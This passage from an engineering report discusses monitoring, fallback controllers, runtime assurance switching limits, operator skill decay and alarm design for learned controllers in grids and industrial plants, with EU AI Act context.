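European law will soon require some of this monitoring. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing or operating the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that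 the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Act divides the work between the company that supplies the system and the company that uses it:

| Supplier | User |
|---|---|
| Design the system to record events automatically | Keep the records under its control for at least six months |
| Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions |
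| Correct a system that doesn't comply with the Act | Suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if the system may be dangerous |

The Act doesn't specify a statistical test, a false-alarm rate or a heartbeat, so monitoring depends largely on the supplier's instructions. If these mention only the controlled temperature, a utility could follow them and still miss a valve that was running out of travel.

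It is also unclear how many learned controllers the Act covers. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. But its formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A program that only makes a heating network cheaper to run probably fits neither description, while a learned frequency controller could fit the second. Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so utilities will have to decide whether retraining counts as such a change.

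The six-month legal minimum for keeping records is too short for several of the faults that monitoring should find. The fouled exchanger took 21 months to overheat a room for the first time, and comparing one January with the previous one takes at least a year of data. A utility that wants to detect slow deterioration will have to keep its records much longer.

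## Operators, safety margins and fallback control

Detecting that a learned controller is failing helps only if something else can take over. The fallback may be a conventional program, a person or an orderly shutdown. It tends to become less dependable the longer the learned controller works well, because operators get less practice and managers have reasons to cut staff and reserves and to run equipment closer to its limits.

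### How a plant comes to depend on its controller

Suppose a grid operator's demand forecasts have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 500 MW, and it holds 1,000 MW in reserve. A learned forecaster then halves the error, so the operator halves the reserve. If the errors follow a bell curve, the risk of running short stays the same until the forecaster fails:

| Situation | Typical error | Reserve | Hours in which the reserve is too small |
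|---|---|---|---|
| Before the learned forecaster | 500 MW | 1,000 MW | 2.3% |
| With the learned forecaster | 250 MW | 500 MW | 2.3% |
| Back to the old forecasts, with the reserve still halved | 500 MW | 500 MW | 16% |

Real grids hold more reserve than this, but the comparison would be similar. A grid that loses its forecaster has seven times the risk it had before the forecaster was installed. The operator can buy more reserve only after noticing the problem, and only if the power stations that used to supply it are still open.

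Keeping the old reserve would avoid this risk but give up much of the benefit. For example, Open Climate Fix estimates that its solar forecasts save £30 million a year, on the assumption that NESO holds less reserve because of them.

Changes around the controller can also make it hard to return to the older method. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) describes two such changes on the Nordic grids, both involving conventional automation. Operators have activated one type of reserve mainly by telephone, and software is taking over that job while the market moves from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. If operators had to return to the telephone, they would need to balance the grid for four times as many periods. A new calculation method also replaces rules of thumb about how much power the lines can carry and lets the grid use more of its capacity. If that calculation failed, operators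 would fall back on cruder limits and probably allow less trade.

There is less evidence that owners cut staff. Some of the grid operators Svensson surveyed expected more control-room positions, with new roles. One operator said fewer reserves were available, but did not blame automation.

### When several AI functions depend on each other

In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) studied how AI could make a microgrid more fragile. A microgrid is a small local grid that can disconnect from the main one and run alone. They looked at five characteristics of a system: how complex its interactions are, how little time or slack there is between steps, whether control is central or local, how much conditions change, and how well the controllers can adapt.

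They applied these to three jobs that researchers have proposed giving to AI. A better demand forecast gives other controllers more time to react, but a bad one can disrupt the several functions that rely on it. For fault detection, AI can distinguish more kinds of fault but may respond too slowly for a small grid, so Gazos and colleagues suggest backing it up with simpler, faster local devices. The energy management system, which decides how to use generators and batteries, relies on the forecasts and the fault detection, which also rely on it.

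The reviewed proposals treated each function separately and did not discuss using AI for all three. If each function worked 99 per cent of the time and failures were independent, all three would be working at once only 97 per cent of the time. Failures that spread from one function to another could also be harder to trace. Replacing only the faulty part might not be enough, because an energy manager trained on AI forecasts could perform badly with conventional ones.

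Gazos and colleagues recommend mapping these dependencies and keeping substitutes ready, such as a conventional controller or a group of local ones. They also want a way to stop the system safely so that people can examine it. They reviewed research published between 2015 and mid-2022, mostly simulations and experiments, so their analysis shows how failures could spread but not how often they do.

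In one scenario, a microgrid is fully automated, and its former operators help AI specialists choose training data and decide when to retrain. This works while they remember running the grid themselves, but their successors will have no such experience.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. People are usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

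Operators need practice to take over a process. Skilled operators move it to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. If the process starts to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or they have misjudged a correction. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill.

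Operators also need to know the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no chance to prepare in this way.

Watching the controller is no easier, since vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check each decision as it happens if the computer decides faster and with more information than they can.

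Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the failure is beyond control, as the autopilot did on China Airlines Flight 006. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than gradually.

The first generation of supervisors had often run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those manual skills. The argument applies at least as strongly to learned controllers, because an operator who disagrees with a neural network's decision can't trace the steps that led to it.

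### Evidence from experiments

Experiments support much of this argument. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse, and they had been less aware of what was happening. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies used real operators in complex workplaces, so the evidence is weaker for experienced operators in realistic plants.

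Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator. The crews worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three levels of computer support. More support did not make them significantly worse at handling a failure, and it improved their score on a measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

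Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was a plant valve that did not close, and that the computer support kept working. Good support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The awareness measure also tested operators on which readings mattered rather than on what those readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If each comparison rests on eight crews, a real difference would have to be about 1.2 times its typical variation from crew to crew for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

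Both results can be right because they concern different failures. A working controller may help operators handle a broken valve, while losing the controller leaves them worse off. Owners of learned controllers have to prepare for both. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe studied expert operators in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. Experience therefore does not seem to remove the problem entirely.

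### What Nordic grid operators expect

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators considered automation essential as the grid became more volatile, but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need.

Svensson's thesis gives detailed answers from what appears to be the same survey:

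| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Tools with more automation will become more common | 15 of 15 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 of 15 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 of 15 |
| My present tools improve my performance | 6 of 15 |
| I am satisfied with my present tools | 4 of 15 |

These 15 people were not a random sample, because the questionnaire went out through contacts at the grid companies and some contacts never replied. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share of optimists could be anywhere from about 32 to 84 per cent. The survey also measured opinions rather than performance.

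The survey comments are more useful than the percentages. One operator wondered whether staff would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to work without automation. Another expected the job to shift to taking over when the system fails, which would require more training for rare events. A third complained that new tools often went into use before they were fully tested, and that training sometimes meant learning on the job. These operators still do much of the work themselves, so their concerns about automation are predictions that a later survey could check.

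Nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. CIGRÉ, the association of grid engineers, also warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI decisions affect operations.

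### Who or what should take over

The right fallback depends on how much time operators have to respond to a failure. If stopping the plant is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends stopping it automatically. Manual shutdown is possible only if the plant can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. An override button like the one Google gave its data-centre operators also requires that time.

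Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop, so something has to stabilise them. If a failure can develop within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge advises against building a plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Many plants can combine a conventional fallback controller with a human operator. The controller takes over at once and holds the plant steady, which gives the operator the quarter or half hour needed to understand the situation and decide what to do.

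### When to switch

Engineers call the automatic version of this arrangement *runtime assurance*. It has three steps:

1. A simple controller that engineers trust runs in the background, ready to take over.
2. A separate monitor repeatedly calculates whether that controller could still bring the plant back to safety.
3. The monitor hands over control before the answer becomes no.

The monitor has to allow for whatever the learned controller might do before the next check, and for the time the fallback needs to take effect. It must therefore switch to the fallback as soon as the plant could, in that time, reach a state from which the fallback could not recover.

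Suppose a chemical reaction releases heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. Without extra cooling, the reactor's deviation above its target temperature grows by 10 per cent a minute. The extra cooling can remove at most 2 degrees a minute:

next deviation = 1.1 × present deviation − extra cooling

At 20 degrees above target, the reaction adds 2 degrees a minute, which is the most the cooling can remove. The fallback can therefore bring the temperature down only while it is less than 20 degrees above target.

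The fallback's cooling starts two minutes after the handover. If the learned controller has wrongly turned off the extra cooling, a small difference in when the monitor switches decides the outcome:

| Deviation at handover | When cooling starts | 10 minutes after that | 30 minutes after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 degrees | 19.4 | 18.3 | 8.8 |
| 17 degrees | 20.6 | 21.5 | 29.9 |

At 17 degrees, nothing has broken and an ordinary high-temperature alarm might not have sounded, but it is already too late to switch.

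If the monitor checks once a minute, the temperature can rise for one minute before the next check and for two more before the cooling starts. The limit for handing over is therefore

1.1³ × deviation < 20

or about 15 degrees. If the thermometer might read 1 degree too low, the limit should be 14. If other disturbances could add up to half a degree a minute, the fallback can recover only from below 15 degrees, and the monitor has to switch at about 10.

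A cautious limit makes needless handovers more likely, and each one interrupts any savings the learned controller provides. Engineers can raise the limit safely by making the cooling stronger or faster, or by checking more often. They could also raise it by replacing the monitor's calculation with a guess about how bad the learned controller is likely to be, but that would remove the protection.

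The switching monitor should not rely on the learned controller's own confidence. Gazos and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail to detect conditions they can't handle. The switching monitor also has to act on the plant's present state, so it can't rely on statistical monitoring that needs hours or days of data, as the monitor for the simulated heating network did. Such statistical monitoring is better at finding slow deterioration.

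The calculation is easy for one temperature but much harder for a national grid, where the outcome depends on thousands of generators, lines and loads. For a grid, engineers have to use cautious approximations, which leave the learned controller less room to operate.

### Bumpless transfer

A handover can itself disturb the plant if the two controllers would issue very different commands. *Bumpless transfer* means setting up the new controller so that its first command matches the old one's last.

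Suppose the dairy's learned controller has the steam valve 70 per cent open and the milk is 2 degrees below its setpoint. The baseline's formula adds a term for the present gap, which is 10 at 5 percentage points per degree, to a term for the sum of past gaps. While the baseline ran in shadow mode, its second term settled at 20 because its commands had no effect. If the baseline took over, it would set the valve to only 30 per cent, and the milk would suddenly get much less steam when it was already too cold.

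To prevent this, the software sets the second term to 70 − 10 = 60 at the moment of handover. The baseline's first command is then 70 per cent, and the baseline adjusts the valve gradually from there. If the controllers use different setpoints, the software can also move from one to the other over several minutes.

Bumpless transfer, in which the fallback controller starts by matching the last command, is a mistake when that command is the problem. In the reactor example, the learned controller had turned off the extra cooling, so bumpless transfer would have kept it off when the plant needed full cooling immediately. Engineers should use bumpless transfer for planned handovers and mild faults, and let the fallback act at full strength in an emergency.

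Returning control to the learned controller needs the same matching, as well as a gap between the limit for switching away and the limit for switching back. If the monitor switches away at a deviation of 15 degrees and back at 14.9, a reactor near the limit could change controllers every few minutes. It would be safer to return control only after the deviation has stayed below, say, 5 degrees for an hour and someone has found out why the handover happened.

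### How a fallback gets out of date

The fallback is a standby function, so it can fail without anyone noticing. Engineers may have tuned it years earlier for equipment that the plant no longer has. Suppose they set it to correct 90 per cent of any deviation in one step, and a technician later fits a larger valve that has 2.3 times the effect. The same command now corrects 207 per cent, so each deviation is 7 per cent larger than the last and in the opposite direction, and the plant never settles. Meanwhile, a learned controller retrained after the valve change could run the plant well.

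The switching limit can also go out of date. If fouling reduces the reactor's maximum cooling from 2 to 1.5 degrees a minute, the fallback can recover only from deviations below 15 degrees instead of 20, so the monitor should switch at about 11 degrees. If nobody has updated the limit, the monitor will still switch at 15, and the deviation will reach about 18 before the cooling starts. The temperature will then keep rising, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

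Engineers should recalculate the limit whenever they find that headroom has shrunk. They should check the fallback's tuning after equipment changes, even if the learned controller needs no adjustment. They should also check the fallback's sensors, communication links and permission to move the valves, since the plant may not have used them together for years.

Human skill declines in a similar way, but it can't be checked by inspecting a setting. Written procedures still describe old screens, and staff leave, so a team that handled the last manual takeover well may have no members left by the next one.

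### Manual operation, drills and days on the baseline

Owners can keep a fallback usable by running the plant on the baseline from time to time, letting operators control the plant by hand, or holding drills in a simulator. The table below compares these options for a learned controller that saves 10 per cent of a plant's energy. The comparison assumes that manual control uses as much energy as the baseline, and that the baseline becomes unusable once in five years on average. The proof-test formula, λτ/2, gives the chance that the baseline can't take over, where λ is the rate at which it becomes unusable and τ is the time between tests.

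| Practice | Energy saving given up | Chance that the baseline can't take over | What operators practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day a year on the baseline | 0.03% | 10% | Handover |
| One day a quarter on the baseline | 0.1% | 2.5% | Handover |
| One day in ten on the baseline | 1% | 0.3% | Handover |
| Half an hour of manual control in each 12-hour shift | 0.4% | Not tested | Routine control |
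| Simulator drills | None | Not tested | Emergencies |

A day on the baseline controller also tests whether it can run the plant in that day's weather, but not whether it can recover from a bad state or cope with the hottest day of the year. Operators practise only the handover, because the baseline controller then runs the plant. For many plants, one day a quarter and another after every major change would be a reasonable minimum. Owners who also want an up-to-date measurement of the learned controller's savings can justify one day in ten, since the same days can be used for both.

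Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Manual control keeps routine skills fresh, but it can waste energy or spoil a product, and it is too dangerous for systems such as grid frequency control. Operators should start in mild conditions, with a wide safety margin and a clear point for handing control back to the controller.

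Simulators let operators practise handling failures that nobody would cause on purpose. The main drawback is staff time. Training 20 operators for two days each takes 40 working days a year, and staff must also keep the simulator up to date. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach a plant's basic behaviour, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. One of Svensson's respondents wanted the training room to have the same layout as the control room.

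No simulator can include a fault that its designers haven't thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, using events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. A drill in which operators know beforehand what will fail and when mostly tests whether they can follow instructions.

The final irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. That spending is hard to defend if the last manual takeover was six years ago. Managers could record how long each team takes to stabilise the simulated plant, so that they have more to judge by than the lack of accidents.

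### Displays and alarms

Operators would be better prepared to take over if they could see what the controller was doing for them. For the cooling example with a disturbance of 10 degrees, a useful display might show:

- the room's temperature, 0.2 degrees above the setpoint
- the estimated temperature without control, 10 degrees above the setpoint
- the valve's remaining travel, and how much of it the hottest expected day would need
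- the distance to the limit at which the fallback takes over
- the date when the fallback last ran the plant, and the time of the newest sensor reading

The second figure, the controller's contribution, depends on an estimate of how the plant responds, so the display should give it as a range. The time of the newest reading matters because screens can look normal after the software behind them has stopped, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

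A display can't replace alarms. Bainbridge pointed out that operators won't keep watching a screen if the computer hardly ever fails. She also cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. A display that led staff to review every command from a learned controller could also make their performance worse.

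But adding an alarm for every sign of trouble would overwhelm operators. With the CUSUM settings from the earlier example, daily tests on 1,000 signals produce about one false alarm a day. If real faults occur once a month, operators will see roughly 33 false alarms for each real one, and they may reasonably start to ignore them. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. One of the Nordic operators complained that the alarm system already gave many events the same priority, which made it hard to know what to react to.

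Audible alarms should signal only problems that someone must deal with within minutes, such as a handover to the fallback or a fallback that has stopped responding. If a valve has lost 5 per cent of its headroom since last month, the loss can go into a weekly report for maintenance staff, with a named person responsible for reading it. If the loss continues until the fallback could no longer recover the plant on a hot day, it should trigger an alarm, even if the temperature is still at its setpoint.
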